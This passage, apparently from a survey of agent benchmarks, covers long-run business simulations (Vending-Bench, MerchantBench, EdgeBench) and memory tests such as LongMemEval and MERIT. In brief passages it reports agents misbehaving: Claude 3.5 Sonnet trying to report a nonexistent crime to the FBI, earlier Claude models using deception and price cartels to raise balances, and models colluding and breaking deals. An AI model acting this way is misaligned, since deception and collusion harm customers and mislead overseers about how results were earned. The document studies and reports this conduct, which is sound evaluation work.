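Time horizons also depend on the type of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. On some tasks, human time may not predict success at all. In SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of more than 1,400 paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR has no explanation for the lack of correlation.

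*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizon with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. These ratios compare real work with extrapolations, not with METR's direct measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in ways other than realism. Still, gaps this large are a good reason not to assume that an agent can take over any job shorter than its horizon. METR also warns against this assumption, and adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

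### What a task's human length leaves out

The horizon formula doesn't include how many actions the agent took, so an agent that writes a correct program on the first attempt gets the same credit as one that needs 300 rounds of debugging.

Human hours may also become a poorer measure of sequential work as projects grow. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but a team can often divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them in parallel. If agents could divide work this way and keep good records, they might complete very long projects without any one agent doing more than a human could do in a week or two. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR,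 has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, which would discount the work people can do in parallel.

Neither measure requires an agent to carry knowledge from one task to the next. METR runs each attempt independently and designs its tasks to need little background. SWE-bench draws many tasks from the same project, but in the standard set-up the agent starts each with an empty context, even if it has just fixed a nearby file. METR's engineers were up to 18 times faster on their own code than skilled outsiders, probably in large part because they already knew the code. An agent can't build up that advantage in a benchmark that starts every task afresh.

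## Runs that last a day or a simulated year

Most of the tasks described so far end as soon as the agent has a working answer. Some benchmarks instead fix the length of the run, at 12 hours or a simulated year, and measure how much the agent achieves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that the number of steps in a task, the size of the context window and the persistence of memory can vary independently. Long runs also differ in what they demand of an agent:

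- **More steps.** The bookshop agent might have to make 500 address changes, each as easy as the last, without slipping.
- **Delayed consequences.** If it spends too much on stock in May, it may be unable to pay a supplier in July.
- **Learning within the task.** Its sales records might show that travel guides sell best before the school holidays, and it can order more of them the next time.

### A vending machine business

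Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, made each step easy so that the main difficulty would be staying coherent, or continuing to make sensible decisions over a long run. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. A typical sale goes like this:

1. The agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails one to ask about its products.
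2. GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's reply, using real information about the company.
3. The agent orders by email, and the goods arrive a few days later.
4. It tells a sub-agent, which stands in for a worker on site, to stock the machine and set prices.
5. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products.
6. The agent has the sub-agent collect the cash, and orders more stock before the machine is empty.

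A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee on ten consecutive days. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes outside the context window.

| Operator | Average final worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
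| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Every model had runs that derailed, usually after the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning a delivery was due, before the goods arrived later that day. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. In another, o3-mini started writing its tool calls as ordinary text and made no valid call for about 1,300 messages.

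Backlund and Petersson argue that a full context doesn't explain these failures. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its history reached the 30,000-token limit, and across nine models the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. This is fair evidence against long inputs as the main cause, but weaker evidence against forgetting, because the harness starts dropping old messages only when the history reaches the limit. However, GPT-4o mini did worse with a limit of 60,000 tokens than with 30,000, so forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation.

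### From coherence to business skill

In the original Vending-Bench, an agent that used fewer messages per day could trade for more days. Vending-Bench 2 gives every model a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. It also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The research organisation Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. The top models earn a small fraction of that.

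Andon Labs considers models increasingly good at staying coherent but still lacking the analytical skills needed for a high score. In a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) says the benchmark's recent purpose is to test whether skills from training on long coding tasks carry over to finding suppliers, negotiating and setting prices. If the best models now rarely derail, differences between their scores mostly reflect those business skills.

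The ranking in Petersson's talk fits this view. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third, while the newer Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Petersson links the drop to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of training meant to develop business skills. Differences in the models' conduct may also have contributed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models used deception to increase their balances and took part in more price cartels than Opus 4.8. The balance alone doesn't show whether an agent earned its money honestly.

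Andon Labs has since run a competition between newer models, each with its own machine on the same street. According to *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Competitors can undercut one another's prices, so this figure isn't comparable with the $63,000 estimate for a single machine.

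In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models managed an online shop for a simulated year in five runs each, and four went bankrupt in some of those runs. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed as early as day 17, before the shop had received any revenue. Failures that early look more like poor cash planning than a gradual loss of coherence.

### An online shop with delayed refunds

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on delayed consequences. The agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days and can act twice a day. It has 26 tools and chooses from 98,843 real products on a Chinese wholesale site. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan.

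When a customer orders something, the shop immediately pays the supplier. The customer's payment, and any refund or bad review, can come up to a week after delivery. Bad outcomes lower the shop's rating, which affects demand for all its products. For example, a fall from just above 3.8 stars to just below cuts demand by 20%. To respond well, the agent has to trace the problem to a product it chose earlier and replace that product.

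Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, running each combination three times. The best combination was Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, a harness that adds code execution, memory and reusable written procedures. It finished with an average of 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan averaged by three people with no experience of online selling. A simple program that replaced products with no recent sales or with supplier problems finished with 24,480 yuan, and six of the 16 combinations finished with less than that.

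Many agents did less as the year went on. *MerchantBench* makes the general point that "long-running does not necessarily mean long-horizon". In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, and took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Qwen3.7-Max once misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty places in the shop. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that fewer products would attract more customers to each, and cut its range from 47 products to three.

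Inactivity explains only part of the gap, though. In the simpler harness, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active all year and made 7,257 tool calls, close to the human average of 8,311, but finished with only 40,890 yuan. The people also chose products that better matched seasonal demand. They used a visual dashboard, which may have helped.

### Improving one solution for 12 hours

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, measures learning within a task. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, optimisation problems, office work, mathematical proofs and games. Each task gives the agent at least 12 hours, and human experts would need 57 hours on average.

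The agent can run its own tests without limit. It can also submit its work to a judge, which runs hidden tests on a separate simulated computer and returns a score or other feedback. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results.

Averaged over many tasks, the scores closely follow this curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid ÷ *t*)^β)

Here *S*(*t*) is the best score reached within *t* hours, *S*max is the score the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time at which the curve reaches half of *S*max, and β sets how sharply it rises. The curve has the same form as METR's time-horizon curve, but it rises with machine time instead of falling with human time.

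For example, if *S*max is 55, *t*mid is 0.8 hours and β is 1, the score after two hours is 55 ÷ (1 + 0.8/2), or 39.3. After 12 hours it is 51.6. These rounded values are close to Claude Opus 4.8's measured averages of 39.0 and 51.3. On this curve, another 12 hours would add less than two points.

Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the averages for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point, so the formula is useful for forecasting. The evidence for this exact shape is weaker, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. Individual tasks also had long plateaus and sudden jumps that the average smooths out.

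Because *S*(*t*) records the best score so far, it can never fall. If an agent's program scores 60 after five hours and a bad change reduces that to 40, *S*(*t*) stays at 60. In one task, an agent reproducing a published analysis of gravitational waves made 224 submissions, of which only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Scoring by the best result is reasonable when a user can keep the best version, but it doesn't suit a task like running a shop, which can't return to an earlier bank balance.

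A longer run can also raise the best score through luck, because it allows more attempts. *EdgeBench* tests this with Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the agent's improvement. But the continuous run kept its files as well as its experience, so part of the 6.9-point advantage may come from having time to finish a large piece of work.

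Newer models also improve faster. On 18 tasks where models had similar first scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025).

### Hidden rules and projects built in stages

In *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agent's whole task is to discover hidden rules. In one of the three environments, it moves around a grid where five letters have hidden effects. One letter adds two points if the number of steps so far is divisible by three, and otherwise subtracts one. The agent can take notes, run code and restart on a new grid, and at the end it must explain what every letter does. Another environment involves rules for transforming sequences of letters, and the third involves the genetics of an invented organism.

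Standard runs average more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens, and runs in the longest settings exceed 400 calls and 200,000 tokens. People scored higher than all five models, none of which is newer than 2025. Allowing more steps didn't reliably raise scores. GLM-4.5 got its best score on the genetics task under the shortest limit, 25 steps. It did better in long runs when the harness cleared its context and had it reread its own notes.

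Luo and colleagues also varied the number of letters on the grid. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% with one letter to 5.6% with five, and they conclude that it had more trouble sustaining its reasoning than working out individual rules. The percentages don't support this well. The agent found an average of 0.34 rules when there was one letter and 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five, so its score fell mainly because there were more rules to find. When there was only one rule, the agent still missed it about two times in three.

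*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides 138 tasks into 32 scenarios, such as building a board game and then adding features to it. Within a scenario, the quality of earlier work affects later tasks. A scenario averages a million tokens and 90 tool calls, or about 21 calls per task. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 56.5%.

If the agent scores below 60% on a task, a simulated user tells it which grading criteria it failed and why. This tests whether an agent can use detailed criticism, but real customers rarely give such a complete list. Mistakes also have milder delayed consequences than in a business simulation, because the agent can go back and fix a faulty program.

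### Where longer runs break down

These benchmarks differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't show the effect of length. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, therefore lengthened tasks in four settings: websites, computer commands, databases and a simulated robot. They did this by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. They define a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so repeating a failed click doesn't make the task longer.

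Success fell sharply beyond a certain task length in every setting, but that length varied. The robot tasks became difficult after only small extensions, while agents coped with longer command-line and database tasks. The published curves cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, so the drop probably comes at different lengths for current models.

As with the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0, the chance of completing every part of a task falls as parts are added, even if the agent handles each one equally well. A sharp fall therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent gets worse as it works. To detect a loss of coherence, researchers need to compare the measured results with the decline expected from the added parts alone.

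Wang and colleagues also attributed 72.5% of the failures to poor plans, misunderstood instructions, missed changes in the environment and accumulating mistakes. The other 27.5% involved false assumptions, information that had dropped out of the context, or instructions that the agent ignored although they were still in the context. A larger memory would help only with failures caused by missing information.

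The shares are uncertain because a language model classified the failures, and the researchers checked it against one person on 40 trajectories. The model's agreement with that person was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so another expert might have produced somewhat different shares.

### What a handful of runs can establish

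An original Vending-Bench run took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens, many of them probably used to reread the model's recent history at each step. Testing one model on all of EdgeBench three times takes 4,824 hours of agent time, or 201 days if the runs are consecutive. Most business simulations have only three to five runs per model because long runs take so much time and so many tokens.

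Five runs can easily miss a serious problem. If an agent derails in one run out of five on average, five runs have a 33% chance of including no failure, and three runs have a 51% chance. An average can also depend on a single success. In the original Vending-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Flash's average profit came from one good run, while the other four failed within days.

In MerchantBench, the winning combination's results varied so much that its average of 59,460 yuan has a standard error of about 19,000 yuan. Its lead of 6,530 yuan over GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence that it is better. The gap of 158,150 yuan between the winner and the human average is much harder to attribute to chance, even though only three people took part. EdgeBench's overall averages are steadier because each combines about 400 runs, but its results on individual tasks average only three runs each.

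Andon Labs studies single decisions more cheaply by copying a real business, including the agent's accumulated history, and simulating what happens next many times. Petersson describes an AI agent running a radio station that played a song associated with Nazi marches when a listener requested it. In 25 repeats per model from the same point, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never. These repeats measure one decision much more precisely than a few complete runs could, but they don't show how often an agent would reach that situation.

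## Memory tested by questions about a past record

An agent running a vending machine can keep notes for a simulated year, but its bank balance doesn't show what those notes contain or whether the agent can find the right one. Many benchmarks test memory more directly, by giving a system a long record and then asking questions about it. A typical test works like this:

1. The harness feeds the record to the system in order, usually as a series of dated conversations.
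2. The system stores something from each conversation, such as the full text, a summary or a list of facts.
3. The harness asks a question dated after the last conversation.
4. The system searches its store, and a language model answers using whatever the search returns.
5. A grader, usually another language model, compares the answer with a reference answer.

Testers can also skip the store and put the whole record in the model's context window, to see whether the memory system adds anything.

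### Questions about old conversations

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoCoMo, a set of conversations in which language models play the two speakers. Each speaker has a personality and a timeline of life events, and human editors corrected inconsistencies. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, spread over up to 32 sessions.

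The set that later papers use has ten conversations and 1,986 questions. Some questions need one fact, some need several, and others involve dates or general knowledge. The rest are adversarial questions, designed to get a model to make something up. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) explains that the usual evaluation drops the adversarial questions and keeps the other 1,540. That makes the test easier, because Maharana and colleagues found that models reading long contexts had particular trouble with the adversarial questions.

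Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, instead built records of a user's chats with an AI assistant. Their 500 questions test five abilities. The counts below follow the breakdown in Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*

| Ability | What the system has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | recall a detail or preference from one conversation | 150 |
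| Combination across sessions | add up or compare details from several conversations | 121 |
| Time | work out when things happened | 127 |
| Updated facts | give the current value of something that has changed | 72 |
| Abstention | recognise that the record doesn't contain the answer | 30 |

Experts wrote each question and the facts needed to answer it. A language model then played a user who reveals those facts in passing. For example, a user who has just bought a car might ask for help with car insurance. The researchers edited these conversations and hid them among unrelated ones. Each record has about 50 conversations and 115,000 tokens in the standard version, LongMemEval-S, and 500 conversations and about 1.5 million tokens in LongMemEval-M.

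### An updated fact and the ways to get it wrong

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question about an updated fact. A user called Barbara mentions her recent promotion to Senior Researcher. When asked "What is Barbara's job title now?", a memory system answers "Lead Research Scientist".

The wrong answer alone doesn't reveal the cause. The system may have failed to store the promotion, kept an older title alongside it, fetched the wrong entry, or fetched the right entry but answered incorrectly.

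HaluMem has separate answer keys for storing facts, updating them and answering questions. It lists about 15,000 facts that a system should store or revise, along with 3,467 questions, and it checks the system after every session instead of only at the end. For example, if a user's health improves to "Good" and later worsens to "Poor", but the store still contains "Good", HaluMem can detect the error even if no question is about the user's health. Chen and colleagues found that systems tended to introduce errors when storing and updating facts, and that these errors carried over into their answers.

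### Longer records and other uses of memory

When unrelated conversations are joined, the abrupt changes of topic can make the relevant one easy to pick out. To avoid this, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues planned a continuous storyline for each of the 100 conversations in their benchmark, BEAM (*Beyond a Million Tokens*, 2025). The conversations range from 100,000 to 10 million tokens, and the longest combine ten linked plans.

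Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. The abilities include those that LongMemEval tests, along with noticing contradictions, putting events in order and following an instruction the user gave much earlier. For most questions, a language model gives the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several small criteria. An answer that meets two of four criteria and partly meets a third would score 2.5 ÷ 4, or 0.625.

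Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, argue that long-context tests are unsuitable for memory, because memory is a compressed version of the past that an agent builds up gradually. Their MemoryAgentBench has 2,071 questions and feeds the records to the agent in pieces. It covers four abilities:

| Ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
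| Retrieval | find a fact in a long set of documents or conversations |
| Learning during the test | sort bank customers' messages into 77 types, using labelled examples from the record |
| Long-range understanding | summarise a novel |
| Selective forgetting | use the later of two contradictory facts |

Two of these labels describe broader abilities than the tasks test. An agent can pass the forgetting tasks without deleting anything if it knows which fact came later. The record also already contains the labelled messages, so an agent that uses them is closer to following examples in a prompt than to learning from its own attempts.

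### Records of agents' own work

An agent's trajectory has less repetition and small talk than a conversation, and any of its file names, error messages or table entries may matter. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests memory with 2,496 questions about trajectories from web browsing, programming, database queries, games and other tasks. Some questions require recalling a step, and others require working out what made an action possible or what state the environment was in.

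Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of the questions correctly with the whole trajectory in context. It scored 46.1% with the best existing memory system and 21.0% with Mem0, a widely used system that stores short extracted facts. With the researchers' own system, which records causes and effects and can run keyword searches, it scored 57.2%. So memory systems can give better results on these questions than the whole trajectory in context, but the ones designed mainly for conversation did not.

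In a smaller experiment in a simulated grid world, Zhao and colleagues separated errors in storing from errors in searching. They first gave the model the original steps that contained the answer, then the memory system's stored version of those steps, and finally had the system search for itself.

| Memory system | Original evidence | Stored version of the evidence | System's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
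| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

HippoRAG2 lost more accuracy in searching than in storing, while MemoryBank lost 20 points, 19 of them in storing. Their final scores are similar, but a developer would need to fix a different part of each system. The model also got more than half the questions wrong when given the original evidence, and better memory would not correct those errors.

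AMA-Bench trajectories average 57,000 tokens, and each question concerns a single trajectory, so the benchmark covers memory within a session, not between sessions. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to many sessions, with 451 questions about records of 100 to 500 trajectories from web agents. The questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, such as where a setting is or which step usually fails. The records contain 25 million or 115 million tokens. The best model without access to the records answered only 14.1% of a subset of the questions correctly.

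### Which benchmarks still separate the best systems

Companies that sell memory systems report many of the highest scores. On LongMemEval-S, ContextStream (2026) reports 96.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 94.9% to 98.0%. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks 2026* (2026) reports 94.4%, and supermemory reports 94.0%. On LoCoMo, Mem0 reports 92.5% and supermemory 93.0%. These LoCoMo scores may be close to the highest meaningful scores, because *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 6.4% of the answer key.

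| Benchmark | A recent high score |
|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 93.0% |
| LongMemEval-S | 96.8% |
| LongMemEval-M | 85.4% |
| BEAM, 1 million tokens | 73.8%, on 300 questions |
| LongMemEval-V2 | 72.5% |
| AMA-Bench | 72.3%, GPT-5.2 with the whole record |

LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S are saturated, but researchers still use them. *ContextFact* (November 2026) relies on both. The longer sets and the agent trajectories leave more room for improvement.

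The LongMemEval-M and BEAM scores come from *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026), which also shows how much LoCoMo scores depend on the grader. The grader accepted 78.3% of one system's answers when it had only the reference answers, and 90.9% of the same answers when it could also consult the original conversations. A gap of several points between two companies' scores may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between their memory systems.

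### When a memory test becomes a reading test

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 60.6% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly when given the whole record, and 87.0% when given only the relevant conversations. Wu and colleagues took this gap as evidence that even strong models needed a better memory mechanism. Since then, models have become much better at reading long records. In October 2026, Yadav gave the whole record to a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8, which is small enough to run locally, and it answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. With Yadav's memory system, the same model answered one fewer question correctly, for a score of 92.6%.

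Other studies made the same comparison with different models. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, tested GPT-5-mini, and *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) includes results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The studies use different graders, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Model that answers | Whole record in context | Best memory system tested | Study |
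|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 92.8% | 92.6% | Yadav |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 49.0% | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6% | 65.6% | *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.2% | 64.0% | Zhou and colleagues |

The last row shows that a large enough context window doesn't guarantee good reading. Zhou and colleagues cut the records to the latest 100,000 tokens, but most of each record still fitted, so the cut probably explains little of the low score. With smaller models, the records may not fit in the context window, which is why *LeanMem* (2026) couldn't run the whole-record comparison with Qwen3-8B. Whether LongMemEval-S tests memory or reading can therefore depend on the model's context window.

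This also affects how large a memory system's advantage appears. supermemory compares its 94.0% on LongMemEval-S with 60.2% for the full record, which is about what GPT-4o scored in 2024. Against the 92.8% that Yadav measured, the advantage shrinks from 33.8 points to 1.2.

The two test conditions differ in when the system has to decide what matters. Suppose Mara, the bookshop customer, mentions while ordering a cookbook that her sister can't eat nuts. A year later, she asks for a baking book for her sister. A model with the whole record in context can search it for relevant remarks after seeing her request. With persistent memory, the harness has cleared the old conversation, so the agent can use the remark only if it chose to save it at the time.

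MemoryAgentBench feeds in the record piece by piece, but this doesn't create this second condition, because an agent can keep every piece in its context. Making the record longer than the context window doesn't create it either, because a system can store the full text and search it once the question arrives, in which case the test measures search. On LongMemEval-S, Zhou and colleagues got 78.0% by searching the original conversations, 14 points more than the best of six systems that had rewritten them as summaries, facts or linked notes. A better search method accounted for much of that lead. On LongMemEval-V2, the coding agent Codex scored 69.3% just by searching files of old trajectories, close to the best system's 72.5%.

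A benchmark could test what a system keeps by limiting the size of its store or by withholding the original conversations. Wu and colleagues used the second method in a small test of ChatGPT in 2024. People held three to six conversations with it, then asked a question in a new one, where it could use only the facts that its memory feature had saved. Running on GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 57.7% of 97 questions correctly, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4o given the full conversations. ChatGPT often overwrote important facts as the conversations went on. These records were about a tenth as long as those in LongMemEval-S, so length can't have been the main problem.

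A memory system that is less accurate than rereading the whole record can still be worth using, because it can cost less. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit estimate that for records of about 100,000 tokens, after about ten questions it becomes cheaper to store facts than to reread the record for each question, even with discounts for repeated text. A benchmark that reports only accuracy does not measure this saving.

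### What the question gives away

Fixed records make errors easy to locate, because every system receives the same material and researchers know where each answer is. But the system does not influence what the record contains. In AMA-Bench and LongMemEval-V2, it receives trajectories from finished runs, so it never has to explore an environment or decide which information to collect.

The questions also make it clear when the system should use its memory. A system asked "What is Barbara's job title now?" can tell that it should search past conversations, and the question contains good search terms. An agent writing Barbara's entry for a conference programme would have to realise for itself that her title might have changed. LongMemEval's 30 preference questions are a partial exception, because the system has to apply what it knows about the user to a new request. BEAM similarly tests whether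 a model keeps following earlier instructions.

Finally, the answers don't affect what happens later in the test. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) calls LoCoMo, LongMemEval, BEAM and HaluMem "answer-producing" evaluations, in contrast to tests that check whether an agent changed its environment correctly. In AMA-Bench, the memory stays fixed after the system reads the trajectory and each question is independent, so a wrong answer loses one point but never leads the agent to take a wrong action or adds a false fact to its memory.

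Zhao and colleagues checked whether their question scores predict success at tasks. They gave one agent six different memory mechanisms, including the whole record in context, and compared its answers with its results in a text game and on database tasks. The linear correlations were 0.96 and 0.98. In the text game, two mechanisms did well on both measures. The other four had similar question scores, from 11.6% to 13.9%, but their success rates ranged from 27.5% to 37.5%. The question scores therefore distinguished the two good mechanisms from the other four but couldn't rank those four. The database results are more convincing because the scores are spread more evenly. In both tests, the questions were about the same kind of work the agent then did, so the correlation may not hold for questions about personal conversations. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with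 near-perfect LoCoMo scores fall to 40–60% on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones.

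## Memory tested by what the agent does next

A memory system that answers questions well may still not help an agent do its work, and few developers test whether it does. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 memory systems that had results on memory benchmarks and found none that also had results on tasks in which an agent acts. The benchmarks in this section grade the agent's actions. Typically, the agent learns something in one session, the harness clears its context, and a purchase or tool call in a later session is correct only if it fits what the agent learned.

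### Purchases that must fit earlier ones

MemoryArena, the benchmark by He and colleagues, has 701 tasks with about seven linked subtasks each. Every subtask is a separate session, and a whole task averages 57 steps.

In a shopping task, the agent buys six products in order within a total budget. It chooses each from five options. Some of these clash with an earlier purchase, and a preference such as the highest rating decides between the rest. One task begins like this:

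1. In the first session, the agent buys a television.
2. In the second, it buys a compact soundbar.
3. In the third, it needs a wall mount. The instructions say that a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount and not with a low-profile one, but they don't say which soundbar the agent bought.

GPT-5-mini identified the soundbar as compact and bought an articulating mount when its full history was in context. When it had to use keyword search over its stored history instead, the search returned the compatibility rules but not the record of the soundbar purchase, and the model bought a low-profile mount.

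In the group travel tasks, one traveller has a finished itinerary and others join one at a time, with requests that refer to earlier travellers' plans. For example, Jasmine wants a breakfast that costs within 10% of Rebecca's lunch on the third day, at a restaurant with a higher rating. Rebecca's lunch cost $48, so the breakfast must cost between $43.20 and $52.80. This time an agent with a memory system did better than one with the full history. MemGPT's summary of about 3,000 characters kept the price and the rating, and the agent using it found a suitable $45 breakfast. The agent with the full history, 20,000 characters that included the price, chose a $19 breakfast.

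The web-search tasks split BrowseComp-Plus questions into conditions and present one per session. The mathematics and physics tasks split a research paper's argument into steps that rely on earlier results. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed.

| Domain | Tasks | Full history in context | Best of five memory systems | Best of four search methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
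| Group travel | 270 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search | 221 | 6% | 24% | 28% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 21% | 19% | 25% |
| Physics | 20 | 50% | 45% | 60% |

Memory helped clearly only in web search, where the histories are longest. The physics differences amount to one or two tasks.

The shopping scores are low partly because all six purchases must be right. GPT-5-mini with its full history made 58% of the purchases correctly, and six independent purchases at that rate would all succeed about 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% correctly, which would give a 24% chance of completing a task, but it completed only 12%. The shortfall could be explained by later purchases being harder than earlier ones, and He and colleagues found that success tended to fall at later subtasks.

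The MemoryArena paper contrasts these results with the near-ceiling scores of memory systems on LoCoMo. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives a figure of 40–60% for such systems on MemoryArena, which is closer to the share of purchases they got right than to the share of tasks they completed. The contrast doesn't show that memory is the cause of the lower scores, since planning a group's trip or deriving a lemma is much harder than recalling a fact from a conversation.

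### A fact planted in one session and needed in another

MERIT, the benchmark in *When Does Memory Help?*, uses much easier tasks, so a failure is more likely to involve memory. The tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in series of four to six sessions. For example, a customer and the agent might agree on a $30 refund, and the customer tells the agent not to pay it yet. In the next session, they change the amount to $45. When the customer later asks for the agreed refund, the agent has to call the refund function with 45 as the amount.

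Two safeguards make sure that the last step depends on memory. When the benchmark generates a task, an automatic check confirms that the needed value appears neither in the later session's inputs nor in the database the agent can search. The grader also counts a success only if the database goes from wrong to right during the scored session. Before this rule, some agents paid the refund as soon as they heard the amount, and then passed the later session without using memory.

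Each agent runs under six conditions:

- no memory
- a full replay of earlier sessions
- retrieval, which fetches stored passages similar in meaning to the request
- a summary that a language model rewrites after each session
- a fact store, which overwrites an old value when a new one arrives
- a hybrid of the fact store and retrieval

In the first experiments, with GPT-4.1 mini, agents without memory solved none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions. They solved 83–100% of the tasks that didn't, so general incompetence doesn't explain the failures. This is much stronger evidence that a benchmark requires memory than a long history would be. The full study covers 23,440 scored sessions, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the other main models, and cost $42.57 to run.

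### Old values next to new ones

When a fact had changed between sessions, the type of memory mattered a great deal. The ranges in this table cover MERIT's three domains.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 30–95% | 45–70% | 37–70% |
| Summary | 100% | 90–100% | 80–100% |
| Fact store | 70–100% | 90–100% | 90–93% |

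A search for the agreed refund can return both the $30 and the $45 passages, with nothing to show which is newer. A full replay preserves their order, and a summary or fact store usually keeps only the latest value. In the first experiments, the hybrid did worse on changed facts than the fact store alone in all three domains, because its retrieval component returned the old values. Adding dates to the retrieved passages might fix much of this, so the result is mainly evidence against undated retrieval.

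Retrieval scores also varied widely between repeats. In customer support, GPT-4.1 mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% in three repeats with newly generated tasks. Some of that variation is chance, because each repeat had only ten series of sessions per domain and difficulty level, but scores for the other kinds of memory varied less.

The quality of the implementation can matter as much as the type of memory. An early version of the summary cut off old text and scored between 0% and 15% on changed facts. Having a language model write the summary raised the score to 70–100%. But on IT tasks that needed several facts, the fact store's score fell from 100% to 40% when a language model replaced hand-written patterns for extracting the facts. A poor score for one fact store is therefore weak evidence about fact stores in general.

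When outdated records were deliberately added at a rate of 30%, the hybrid's success rate in customer support fell by 25 percentage points. The fact store's fell by 20 points, though that drop was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Acting on an outdated record can be worse than forgetting, because an agent that has forgotten an address can ask for it, while one with an old address may send the parcel there without checking.

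### Correct values that agents don't use

In the first experiments, retrieval returned the correct, current value in 55 of the sessions that needed a changed fact. GPT-4.1 mini failed to act on it in 25 of those 55 sessions (45%). A question-answering benchmark that checked only whether the memory system found the fact would have counted all 55 as successes.

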